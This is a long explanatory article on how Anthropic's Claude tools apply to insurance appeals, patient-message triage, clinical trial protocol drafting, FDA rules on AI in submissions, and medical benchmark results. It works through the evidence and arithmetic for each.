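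So far the total amount of review hasn't clearly risen. Insurers that signed a voluntary pledge in 2025 say they have removed prior authorization from 11% of the services that required it. Yet in the American Medical Association's December 2025 survey, doctors reported 40 requests a week, about the same as before. AI could also reduce the paperwork for doctors, as Duke hopes it will, and fewer of them might then give up on requests.

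The objection is strongest for treatments that doctors seldom misuse, where more review would mostly add delay. It is weak for skin substitutes, where too little review probably cost Medicare billions of dollars. WISeR should provide better evidence, because CMS plans to compare the six states with others over six years. In the meantime, a payer that adopts the skill could publish how many services it reviews, how quickly it decides, and how often appeals reverse its denials.

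## Claims appeals and patient messages

Anthropic's January announcement also listed claims appeals, care coordination and sorting patient messages as work Claude could do. The launch included connectors that help with some of this work, but no skill written for it, so a hospital that wants Claude to draft appeals or sort messages has to write its own instructions.

Using Claude for patient messages takes more preparation than using it for appeals. Anthropic said the CMS connector would help build stronger appeals, but none of the new healthcare connectors links to a patient portal, the website where patients write to their doctors. The hospital's programmers would have to build that link first.

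### What an appeal has to show

An appeal has to address the reason for the denial. If the plan says a claim arrived late, the hospital needs proof of the date it was sent, and information about the patient's illness won't help. If the plan disputes medical necessity, the appeal has to show that the patient met each condition of the coverage rule at the time.

Medicare's rule for skilled nursing facilities, for example, requires that the patient need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, in practice, be able to get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. The health company UnitedHealth Group quotes the rule in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Suppose an 82-year-old man is recovering from a broken hip in one of these facilities. After 16 days his Medicare Advantage plan stops paying because he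 can walk with a frame and could continue his therapy at home.

| What the appeal must show | Evidence Claude could look for |
|---|---|
| He needed skilled care | Therapy notes that describe treatment only a professional can give, such as retraining his balance |
| He needed it daily | Dated notes from the days around the plan's cut-off |
| He couldn't practically get it at home | Notes about the stairs in his house, his wife's inability to lift him, or a lack of home therapists |

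Claude would take the reason and the deadline from the denial letter, search the chart for evidence on each condition, and draft a letter that cites each passage by date. It should also report evidence against the appeal, such as notes showing therapy only twice a week, because the plan's reviewer will probably notice it. The CMS connector wouldn't help much because it searches national and local coverage determinations. This rule is in federal law and chapter 8 of the Medicare Benefit Policy Manual, so somebody has to give Claude the text.

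Claude can't supply facts that nobody recorded. In the dispute over the knee patient's overnight stay, it could find her surgeon's note about her heart condition in a long chart within seconds. But if the surgeon was worried about her condition and never wrote that down, the appeal needs a statement from the surgeon.

### How often appeals succeed

The most detailed public figures on denied claims cover HealthCare.gov, the federal site where people buy their own insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denials among 451 million in-network claims, or 19%. Patients appealed about 263,000 of them, roughly three in a thousand. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but its totals give 63%, perhaps because insurers' counts below ten are left out.

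Patients therefore won about a third of these appeals, far below the success rate for prior authorization appeals in Medicare Advantage. But the HealthCare.gov figures cover claims made after treatment, not requests for prior authorization. They also don't count a claim as denied if the provider corrects and resubmits it and the insurer then pays, so the easiest cases may never reach an appeal.

Patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can often go to an independent reviewer, but only about 4% of those with HealthCare.gov plans did. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Claude could help by telling patients that they may have this right and when it expires. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage members or their providers appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019.

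Hospitals contest denials more often than patients do. Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* gives figures from Kodiak Solutions, which analyses hospitals' billing. Providers overturned 42.1% of first denials made on clinical grounds in 2025, a slightly smaller share than the year before. The median rate of final denials rose from 2.5% to 2.7%. Kodiak Solutions' *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials* reports losses of more than $48 billion for the year across about 2,300 hospitals, but that total includes bills that patients didn't pay.

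### When both sides use AI

Many hospital managers fear an automated contest in which an insurer's software denies claims, a hospital's software appeals them, and the insurer's software answers the appeals. Shannan Bolton, an executive at Stanford Health Care, told HFMA's *Denials Management* that payers are getting better at using AI and "the denials are coming faster than we can keep up". Kodiak's national figures in the same article show the initial denial rate rising only slightly, from 11.41% in 2024 to 11.65% in the first eleven months of 2025, and the rise could have causes other than AI.

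The fear makes more sense for appeals, because so few people file them now. Suppose an appeal takes $100 of staff time and succeeds 40% of the time. A hospital would appeal only claims worth more than $250. If Claude reduced the cost to $10, any claim above $25 would be worth appealing. If patients and providers appealed even 5% of HealthCare.gov denials, insurers would receive about 16 times as many appeals as in 2024. Some of those patients would get money they were owed. But insurers would have a strong reason to automate their replies, and independent reviewers could face a much longer queue. Disputes automated on both sides might also stall, since most cases never reached a final decision when Chen and colleagues tested a provider's AI agent against a payer's.

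The usual reply is that AI will produce claims with fewer errors, leaving less to dispute. Sandeep Dadlani, then UnitedHealth's chief technology officer, made this argument in Fortune's *UnitedHealth CTO says AI investments can help a healthcare system* (2025). He said early experiments showed that AI could fill in some of the information missing from claims. A survey by Experian Health, which sells billing software, also supports this argument. Gale's *Infographic* (2025) reports that the survey found inaccurate data and authorization problems to be the main causes of denials. Only 14% of the providers used AI to reduce denials, but most of those that did reported fewer denials. These providers chose the tools themselves and may have improved their billing in other ways too.

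KFF's data give a rough idea of how much cleaner files could help. Administrative problems, such as missing information or a duplicate claim, made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials, and a missing authorization or referral made up another 9%. Better paperwork could prevent many of these, but it would do little about the 13% that concerned services the plan excludes. Medical necessity accounted for only 5%, and the two sides can disagree about it even when the file is complete. Insurers put 36% under "other", so the real shares could be quite different.

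Cleaner files would therefore probably reduce the number of disputes, while cheaper appeals would prolong the ones that remain. This may matter most for hospital stays. Kodiak found that first denials of inpatient claims on clinical grounds rose by more than 12% in 2025, and a complete file may not settle those disputes because they are about judgement.

### The Optum partnership

Optum, the health-services arm of UnitedHealth Group, announced a partnership with Anthropic on July 13, 2026. Optum works on both sides of the claims system, since its parent owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and Optum itself has the country's largest physician network and claims clearinghouse. More than 100 clients use its billing platform, Optum Integrity One, according to the Becker's article *Optum partners with Anthropic*.

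Dadlani, who now runs Optum's technology business, Optum Insight, wrote in a post that the company was "deploying Anthropic's Claude" to reduce administrative work and make everyday interactions clearer. Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic bets bigger on healthcare with Optum tie-up, UST integration* quotes the post and notes that Optum gave few details and no specific uses or timeline, so it is unclear whether Claude is, for example, summarising phone calls or checking claims.

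Dadlani wrote, "Clinicians stay in control," and Optum said in its own statement that AI "supports clinical judgment, it does not replace it". Neither promise clearly stops an insurer from letting software reject a claim for a missing form, because administrative denials like this require no clinical judgement. They are also much more common than denials for medical necessity, at least on HealthCare.gov.

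### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth already faces a lawsuit alleging that it used a prediction tool in place of doctors to deny care. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued in November 2023. The tool, nH Predict, comes from the Optum subsidiary naviHealth and estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. The case began long before the partnership and doesn't concern Claude.

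In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case now depends on whether the company kept that promise, and the court doesn't have to decide whether each patient needed more care.

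UnitedHealth denies the allegation. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. It says that only the roughly 122 physicians who serve as medical directors can deny care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict. But it also says coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay. A prediction could therefore affect when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if a doctor makes every denial independently.

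InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is true, coordinators had a reason to refer patients for denial when the predicted date arrived, whatever the official procedure said.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence on these points. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) covers the tool's goals, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, the savings UnitedHealth expected, and how the company evaluated and paid the coordinators. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's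 denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The algorithm may not have caused the increase, since naviHealth's staff took over reviews at the same time.

A trial is unlikely before December 2027, the date set in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026). The magistrate judge has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others.

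In October the Texas attorney general also opened an investigation of UnitedHealth over "alarming reports" of denied care (Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). The company's own latest audit found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies, but it didn't examine how staff apply them, which is the main issue in the lawsuit (Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

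### Care coordination

Care coordination means making sure that one clinician's work leads to the next step. For example, a surgeon may refer a patient to a cardiologist, but nobody books the appointment. With access to the hospital's records, Claude could list every referral that has no appointment after two weeks. Ordinary software can do this too if staff enter referrals in a standard form. Claude would be more useful when the only record of a referral is a sentence in a doctor's letter.

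UST, a technology company, is building Claude into CarePath, a platform that insurers and providers use for claims, member services and care coordination. Claude suggests next steps, and Fierce Healthcare quotes Anthropic as saying that each one "routes to a person for approval before it reaches a member". That person can stop a bad suggestion but won't see a referral that Claude overlooks.

### Urgent messages and false alarms

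Triage means sorting cases by urgency. A nurse should see a message about chest pain before a request to move an appointment, even if the request arrived earlier. Some urgent messages are harder to spot. A patient might ask for more ibuprofen and mention in the last line that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding.

Claude can miss an urgent message or flag a harmless one. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 10 of them urgent, and its system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. On average, the result would be:

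| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All messages | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The system finds 9 or 10 of the urgent messages but also raises about 50 false alarms, so five out of six flags are wrong. Most flags are wrong because harmless messages are so common that 5% of them far outnumber the urgent ones. If 100 of the 1,000 messages were urgent, the same system would produce 95 correct flags and 45 false alarms.

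Fifty false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only moves a message to the front of the queue. An urgent message would wait behind about 500 others on average without triage, but behind about 30 if it were flagged. The same 50 alarms would be a serious problem if each one woke a doctor at night, because the doctor might start to ignore them.

A clinic can miss fewer urgent messages by telling Claude to flag anything doubtful. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 99% and lowers specificity to 85%. For every 10,000 messages, the clinic would then miss one urgent message instead of five, but false alarms would triple to about 1,500, or roughly 250 extra false alarms for each additional urgent message found.

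When triage fails to flag an urgent message, the harm depends on what happens to the unflagged messages. If a nurse reads them all the same day, the patient with black stools waits a few hours. If Claude drafts a reply about the ibuprofen and a busy nurse approves it without rereading the message, nobody may notice the bleeding. A clinic should therefore use triage to decide which messages staff read first, but staff should still read every message.

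Anthropic's announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for this task, so a hospital should test Claude on past messages from its own patients. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since a system that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time in this example. A random sample of 1,000 messages could also mislead, because it would contain only about ten urgent ones, and a system that catches 75% of urgent messages would catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The hospital could estimate sensitivity better by testing Claude on several hundred messages that clinicians have already judged urgent, then measure false alarms separately on ordinary messages.

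## Clinical trials and regulatory submissions

A new drug usually begins in a laboratory, where scientists look for a compound that acts on a disease and test it in cells and animals. Before giving the compound to people, a company must send an Investigational New Drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. Researchers use phase 1 trials to look for a suitable dose, phase 2 trials to look for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. If the results are good, the company applies to the FDA again for permission to sell the drug. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the whole process costs more than $2.5 billion and that about a third of trials fail in phase 1.

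In January 2026 Anthropic extended Claude for Life Sciences beyond the laboratory to clinical trials and regulatory work, though in October 2025 it had already listed drafting and reviewing regulatory submissions among Claude's uses. Most of the new tools were still for laboratory scientists. Of the seven new connectors, only Medidata and ClinicalTrials.gov deal mainly with trials, and none links Claude to the FDA's databases. Most of the new skills help with research, for example by converting data from laboratory instruments into a standard format. The clearest step towards trials was the sample skill for writing a trial protocol.

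### What the new connectors do

| Connector | What a user can do with it | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Medidata | Look up how quickly past trials enrolled people and how well individual sites performed | Trials |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Find registered trials and read their designs, entry rules and outcomes | Trials |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Read preprints, which are papers that scientists post before formal publication | Research |
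| Open Targets | Find and rank the biological targets that a drug for a disease might act on | Research |
| ChEMBL | Look up drugs and other bioactive compounds | Research |
| ToolUniverse | Run any of more than 600 scientific tools to test a hypothesis or compare methods | Research |
| Owkin | Use Owkin's Pathology Explorer agent to detect cells and map tumours in images of tissue | Research |

Suppose a small company wants to develop a drug that keeps people with heart failure out of hospital. Its scientists could ask Claude to find promising targets in Open Targets, look up compounds that act on them in ChEMBL, and check preprint servers for competitors' recent work. They should read the preprints carefully, since these may not have been peer reviewed yet. Owkin's agent would probably be of little use to them because it is mainly for analysing tumours.

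ClinicalTrials.gov becomes more useful once the company has a drug to test. Claude can search the registry by condition, treatment, sponsor, location, phase and status, then open a trial to see who could join and what the researchers measured. The registry is public, and the connector costs nothing extra.

Medidata's data is private. Only customers of its Study Feasibility product can use the connector, and Medidata has to enable it for them. A customer could ask which hospitals enrolled heart-failure patients fastest in earlier trials, and avoid those that signed up but recruited almost nobody. Anthropic also describes Claude using Medidata's data to spot enrolment problems before they delay a trial. That requires current data, but the connector's description mentions only historical data, so a company that wants to monitor a live trial would need to ask Medidata whether the connector provides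 current data too.

### How Claude drafts a protocol

The instructions in Anthropic's *Clinical Trial Protocol Skill* cover both drugs and devices. Claude works in this order:

1. It asks for the drug or device and the condition it is meant to treat. The user can add technical documents or earlier research.
2. It looks for similar trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and for related products and guidance in the FDA's online databases. It then recommends a regulatory route, a type of study and possible endpoints, which are the outcomes the trial will measure.
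3. It writes the first six sections, including the trial's design and the rules on who may take part. A small program calculates the sample size.
4. It writes two sections on the treatment itself.
5. It writes the last four sections, on assessments, statistics and the running of the trial, then pauses so that the user can review the draft.
6. It joins the sections into one document.

A user who wants only the background research can stop after the second step and keep a summary. Claude saves its work to files as it goes, so it can resume after an interruption. A company can also add its own template. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, and the FDA publish a suggested format for phase 2 and 3 trial protocols, the *NIH-FDA Phase 2 and 3 IND/IDE Clinical Trial Protocol Template* (2017).

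The second step needs the most attention from a reviewer. Unless Claude specifies otherwise, the registry search returns only trials that are still recruiting. Those are the right trials for studying competitors, but they seldom have results yet, and the company needs results from completed trials to estimate how often patients return to hospital. Claude then saves at most ten of the trials and only excerpts of the FDA's guidance. In later steps it reads these files and ignores the earlier conversation, so if the excerpts omit a rule on monitoring patients' kidneys, Claude may write the safety section without it. An expert could keep that mistake from spreading through the draft by checking the research summary before Claude continues.

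The instructions have smaller problems too. They give two different names for the file that covers the last step, so Claude may have to search for it. They also label the sample-size program "validated" but include no information on who validated it or how.

Scripps AI Enablement's *Draft a Phase 2/3 clinical-trial protocol from an indication brief* describes the draft as a starting point for human review, and Anthropic does not present it as a finished protocol. The skill's disclaimers require a sample-size check by a biostatistician, reviews by clinicians and lawyers, a meeting with the FDA, and approval from an ethics board before a study begins. Kauderer-Abrams has also warned against running Claude without people. The hospital agreement's exclusion of skills matters less here than for prior authorization, because a protocol describes future participants and needs no patient records.

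### Choosing the number of participants

Suppose 30% of heart-failure patients on current treatment return to hospital within six months, and the company hopes its drug will reduce this to 20%. (These figures are invented.) The trial has two groups of equal size, called arms. Both get current treatment, and one also gets the drug while the other gets a placebo.

The company wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. It also sets a two-sided error rate of 5%. If the drug does nothing, the trial then has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, whether good or bad. A standard formula gives the number of people in each arm:

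```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)²
  = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01
  ≈ 290.1, rounded up to 291
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the results in each arm would vary by chance. The company divides by the square of the expected improvement, so a slightly more optimistic guess makes the trial much smaller:

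| Assumptions | People per arm |
|---|---|
| A fall from 30% to 20%, with 80% power | 291 |
| A fall from 30% to 18% | 195 |
| A fall from 30% to 22% | 468 |
| A fall from 30% to 20%, with 90% power | 389 |
| A fall from 25% to 16.7%, the same reduction by a third | 369 |
| A fall from 30% to 20%, if 10% of participants drop out | 324 |

The company has a financial reason to assume 18%. With 20 hospitals each enrolling one person a month, it would need about 29 months to enrol 582 people but less than 20 months to enrol 390. If the drug actually lowers the rate to 20%, a trial with 195 people per arm has only about 63% power, so the company would have more than a one in three chance of missing a drug that works.

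Claude can do this arithmetic correctly and still produce a bad trial, because the formula can't show which assumption is right. In Scripps AI Enablement's instructions, the user supplies the drug, the condition, the phase and the expected effect, and someone has to justify the expected effect. Results from earlier trials can help, but their patients may have been older or sicker, or may have had worse treatment than patients get now.

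The company also has to decide how small a benefit would still matter. For a cheap pill with few side effects, keeping three more people in a hundred out of hospital might be worthwhile. A drug that damages some patients' kidneys would need to have a larger benefit. Doctors and patients can disagree about the threshold, and it can't be looked up in a registry.

The definition of an event matters just as much. If the company counts emergency department visits as well as hospital stays, it will record more events and may need fewer people, but the trial might show only that the drug prevents short visits. If it counts only deaths, a positive result would be more important, but the trial might need thousands of people. Claude can list the endpoints that similar trials used and draft a case for each, but the company, its statisticians and the FDA still have to choose one.

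The sample size also depends on the formula. Another common version gives 294 people per arm, or 313 with a cautious correction. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing 20% to 18%, but a statistician should know which formula the program used.

### How well models design trials

Early tests showed why Anthropic gives this calculation to a program. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose wrong formulas and statistical tests, and failed to account for dropouts even when the researchers had specified how many to expect. A program prevents arithmetic errors, but Claude still has to choose the right test and enter the dropout rate.

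The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports a more encouraging result for the skill's research step. Markey and colleagues had GPT-4 write sections of trial protocols. On its own, it scored above 80% for relevance and medical terminology but 40% or less for clinical logic and for references. When the researchers gave it regulatory guidance and data from ClinicalTrials.gov, its scores for clinical logic and references rose to about 80%. Anthropic's skill gives Claude the same two kinds of material. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the improvement is more informative than the scores.

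Copying earlier trials is risky, though, as Tang and colleagues explain for phase 1 cancer trials. Researchers used to look for the highest dose patients could tolerate. Under Project Optimus, the FDA now wants them to find the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm, and statisticians have developed better methods for doing so. Most trials in the registry therefore follow an approach that experts would no longer recommend. A model that uses similar trials as examples could reproduce an outdated design and cite many earlier trials to support it.

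Tang and colleagues built their November 2026 benchmark from 617 of these trials. They used expert rules to assign each one a modern design, then asked five models, including Claude Opus 5, to recommend one. They counted an answer as correct if it belonged to the same class of methods as the reference design. On average the models did much better with more information:

| Information given to the models | Correct class of design | Average across classes, counted equally |
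|---|---|---|
| Basic description of the trial | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Details from the protocol added | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| Protocol details and facts that experts had inferred | 80.6% | 53.1% |
| Protocol details and the experts' decision tree | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| All of these | 86.8% | 72.8% |

The right-hand column is the harder test because a few common designs dominate the collection, so a model can score well overall by always recommending them. Claude Opus 5 scored 15.2% there with the basic description and 76.4% with all the information provided, while GPT-5 scored 25.9% and 78.7%.

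The models were weakest at inferring facts that nobody had written down. For example, when a trial adds a new drug to a standard one whose dose is already known, only the new drug's dose is in question, but models sometimes recommended a design for finding both doses at once. More often, they misjudged whether side effects would appear too late to guide the dose for the next patients. Judging this requires comparing how fast patients will join with how long the side effects take to develop.

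The decision tree helped because it made the models answer one question at a time. This fits the earlier prior authorization benchmark, in which GPT-5.5 did worse without the handbook's workflow instructions. The result also suggests that a company could improve Anthropic's skill by writing down the questions its statisticians ask and having Claude answer each one before drafting.

The benchmark is limited evidence of the quality of Claude's drafts. The reference answers follow one group's rules, but several designs can be reasonable for the same trial. The scores with everything supplied are also generous, because the models were given the same tree that produced the answers. Experts had to correct 31 of the 51 trials first labelled as testing a combination of drugs, so the distinction is hard for people too. A phase 3 heart-failure trial also raises different questions from a phase 1 cancer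 trial.

### Drafting, finding gaps and answering the FDA

Drafting a regulatory document mostly means summarising other documents. An IND can include 50 to 70 study reports that someone has to summarise for the FDA. If Claude misstates a dose in the summary, a reviewer can find the error by checking it against the original report.

Finding gaps means checking whether the file contains everything it should. Claude's mistakes are harder to notice in this task because a missed gap leaves nothing on the page to correct. Claude should check the file against the FDA's list of requirements, since a draft that omits a study may also omit any mention of it. *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o reviewed the statistical plans of trials against the FDA's guidance, and ChatGPT and Grok graded the reviews. This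 is a weak test because a model may overlook the same gap when grading as when reviewing.

Answering the FDA's questions can require facts that aren't in any document. If the agency asks why a company excluded three participants from its analysis, Claude can find their records and draft a reply. But if nobody recorded the reason, the draft may give a plausible one that the company can't support. Someone who worked on the trial has to supply the reason, and the statisticians may need to repeat the analysis with those participants included.

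Anthropic included the second and third of these tasks in its January announcement but gave no results for either. The best evidence on drafting comes from another company's software. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AutoIND, an AI drafting tool, on two old INDs from the drug company Takeda. Employees of Takeda and of Weave, which sells AutoIND, ran the test. AutoIND used GPT-4-turbo to summarise the laboratory and animal studies.

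It produced complete first drafts in 3.7 hours from 18,870 pages and in 2.6 hours from 11,425 pages. The companies estimate that people would have needed about 100 hours for each, so they claim a 97% saving. They measured the AI's time but relied on experienced writers' estimates for the human time. They also left out the time needed to fix the AI's drafts. If fixing an AI draft took 40 hours longer than revising a human one, the saving on the first IND would fall to about 56%.

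An experienced regulatory writer gave the drafts 69.6% and 77.9% of the available points. Nobody scored a human first draft in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse these were. The drafts scored more than 89% on factual correctness but did badly on emphasis. The toxicology summaries, which cover harmful effects, earned only 6.7% and 37% of the points for emphasis because they described methods at length and gave important findings too little prominence. They were also three to five times as long as they should have been. An FDA reviewer could miss the most important result in such a summary, even if the summary were accurate.

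Eser and colleagues report that the drafts had no critical regulatory errors, but this is hard to reconcile with the two examples of such errors they gave in advance. One was leaving out the mandatory analysis of dose formulations, which checks what the animals actually received. Every draft left it out. The other was getting the "no observed adverse effect level" wrong, which is the highest dose that caused no observed harm. The AI assigned such levels to studies in cells, where they don't apply. Perhaps the assessor thought that neither mistake would have changed the FDA's view of these two drugs, but a company preparing a real IND would still have to fix both.

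Claims about Claude itself come mostly from companies that sell or use it. The consultancy Deloitte built a protocol-writing tool on Claude for AstraZeneca, and says the tool has sped up first drafts and shortened review cycles. In Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, the diagnostics company Cepheid says it uses Claude to speed up regulatory documents, and the software company Schrödinger says it can write code up to ten times faster "in some cases". Anthropic chose these quotations for a sales page, and they don't include a comparison that an outsider could check.

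### The FDA's position on AI in submissions

The FDA lets companies use AI to write submissions. Its main statement on the subject, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a draft and would not be legally binding even when final. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI that saves work, such as by drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study's results.

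If Claude summarises a finished animal study and a toxicologist checks the summary, the work probably falls outside the draft guidance. The guidance does apply if a model measures tumours on scans and the company uses the measurements to show that its drug works. It is less clear whether the guidance covers drafting a trial protocol. Claude only writes the draft, but the text determines which dose people receive and how often doctors test their kidneys, so a mistake could affect their safety. The FDA encourages companies to ask early when they are unsure.

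For AI within its scope, the FDA proposes seven steps. In the tumour example, the company would:

1. state the question, such as whether the tumours shrank;
2. define the model's role, including whether a radiologist also reads the scans;
3. assess the risk if the model is wrong;
4. plan how to show that the model is reliable enough for this role;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any departures from the plan;
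7. decide whether the model is adequate.

The amount of evidence should match the risk. A company would need less evidence if two radiologists checked every scan than if it relied on the model alone.

The draft dates from January 2025, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it. The drug centre's overview, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still calls it a draft. The centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. On January 14, 2026, three days after Anthropic's launch, FDA (2026) released ten principles, written with the European Medicines Agency, for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. In July, RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reported that the centre had added AI to its list of topics for planned guidance.

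Changes in leadership make the timing uncertain. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, who was an FDA contact for the draft guidance before leaving the agency, said it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are". Companies looking for the current rules also have to search for "super intelligence", because an executive order has federal agencies using that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

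Under Makary, the FDA introduced its own language model, Elsa, which helps staff write and summarise reports. A company's model might summarise a toxicology study, and Elsa might then summarise that summary. If the company's draft underemphasises a harmful effect, the effect could be missing from the version a reviewer reads first. The company can reduce this risk by having a toxicologist decide which findings belong at the top of its draft.

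### Claude Science and the CRISPR dispute

Anthropic's later work has moved back towards laboratory research. The company now offers Claude Science, which analyses biological data and searches the research literature, and RAPS's *Recon* reported that it had partnered with the drug company Novo Nordisk on drug development. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than Anthropic suggested.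 Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

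## The medical benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic supported the January launch with two medical test scores for Claude Opus 4.5. The model completed 92.3% of the tasks in MedAgentBench, which simulates work in a hospital's record system, and answered 61.3% of the questions correctly in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. Anthropic showed the scores in a chart, and *Anthropic Launches HIPAA-Ready Claude Agents and Tools for Healthcare and Life Sciences* gives them in text. Both the high score and the low one depend heavily on how the tests work. MedAgentBench consists of short tasks with detailed instructions, and more than a quarter of the answers in the original MedCalc-Bench key are probably wrong.

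Anthropic ran both tests with tools and up to 64,000 tokens (nearly 50,000 words) of extended thinking, the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. For the calculations, Claude could also run Python code to do the arithmetic. Anthropic didn't say which version of MedCalc-Bench it used, and the version matters a great deal.

### How MedAgentBench works

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes 300 tasks written by two internal-medicine physicians. The Stanford team built a simulated record system that follows the FHIR standard and filled it with de-identified profiles of 100 real patients, with the dates shifted. The profiles contain about 785,000 records, including test results, diagnoses and drug orders.

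Half of the tasks only require finding information, such as a patient's average blood sugar over the past day. The other half require a change to the record, such as ordering a test or documenting a blood pressure. The model has at most eight turns per task, and in each turn it can read from the record, write to it or finish. It gets one attempt at each task, because a single wrong action could harm a patient.

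A program compares the model's answers with a reference solution and checks the model's orders against rules the researchers wrote by hand. In the original version, the system never carries out the orders. It only confirms that the request is readable and returns a success message. The program is strict about format. One model correctly answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" but failed because the program accepted only the number.

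When the test came out in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 69.67%. It completed 85.33% of the tasks that required only finding information and 54% of those that required making a change. It completed every one-step task, but only 23.33% of those with three or more steps.

### A potassium order

One type of task has the model check a patient's latest potassium level and order a supplement if it is too low. The hospital's instructions give the codes for the test and the drug, a target of 3.5 mmol/L, and a dose of 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 below the target. Suppose the patient's level was 3.6 yesterday and is 3.2 this morning. The model has to:

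1. search her laboratory results for potassium;
2. choose this morning's result;
3. work out that 3.2 is three steps of 0.1 below the target, so the dose is 30 mEq;
4. write an order with the right patient, drug, dose and route;
5. finish in the required format.

If the model used yesterday's result, it would order nothing and fail. It would also fail if it calculated the dose correctly but put the wrong patient number in the order. These mistakes and a badly formatted answer all count the same in the score, although only some of them could hurt anyone.

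A doctor would usually also want to know about the patient's kidneys, because damaged kidneys remove potassium slowly and a supplement could raise it to a dangerous level. The sample instructions don't mention kidneys. A model that asked about them instead of placing the order would probably fail the task, even if its caution was justified.

### What 92.3% means over several tasks

Suppose a piece of hospital work consists of five tasks, Claude has a 92.3% chance of completing each one, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all five succeed is:

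```
0.923 × 0.923 × 0.923 × 0.923 × 0.923 ≈ 0.67
```

Claude would therefore make at least one mistake in about a third of cases. With ten tasks, the chance of making no mistakes would fall to 45%.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A score of 92.3% means that Opus 4.5 failed about 23 of the 300 tasks. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a later test with longer tasks, reports that the 300 tasks come from only ten templates, an average of 30 tasks each. If all 23 failures came from one template, Claude would fail about three-quarters of the tasks of that kind and none of the others. A job of five tasks would then usually fail if it included that kind and nearly always succeed otherwise. Anthropic's announcement doesn't break down the results by type of task, so a hospital can't tell whether its jobs would include the tasks Claude tends to fail.

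Longer tests better indicate how a model will perform on long tasks. In the χ-Bench tests of insurers' work described earlier, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 41.3% of its attempts.

### How MedCalc-Bench works

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use to work out doses and risks. The test has 1,047 items, each with a patient note and a question that requires one of the calculators. The model has to recall the rule, find the right values in the note and do the calculation.

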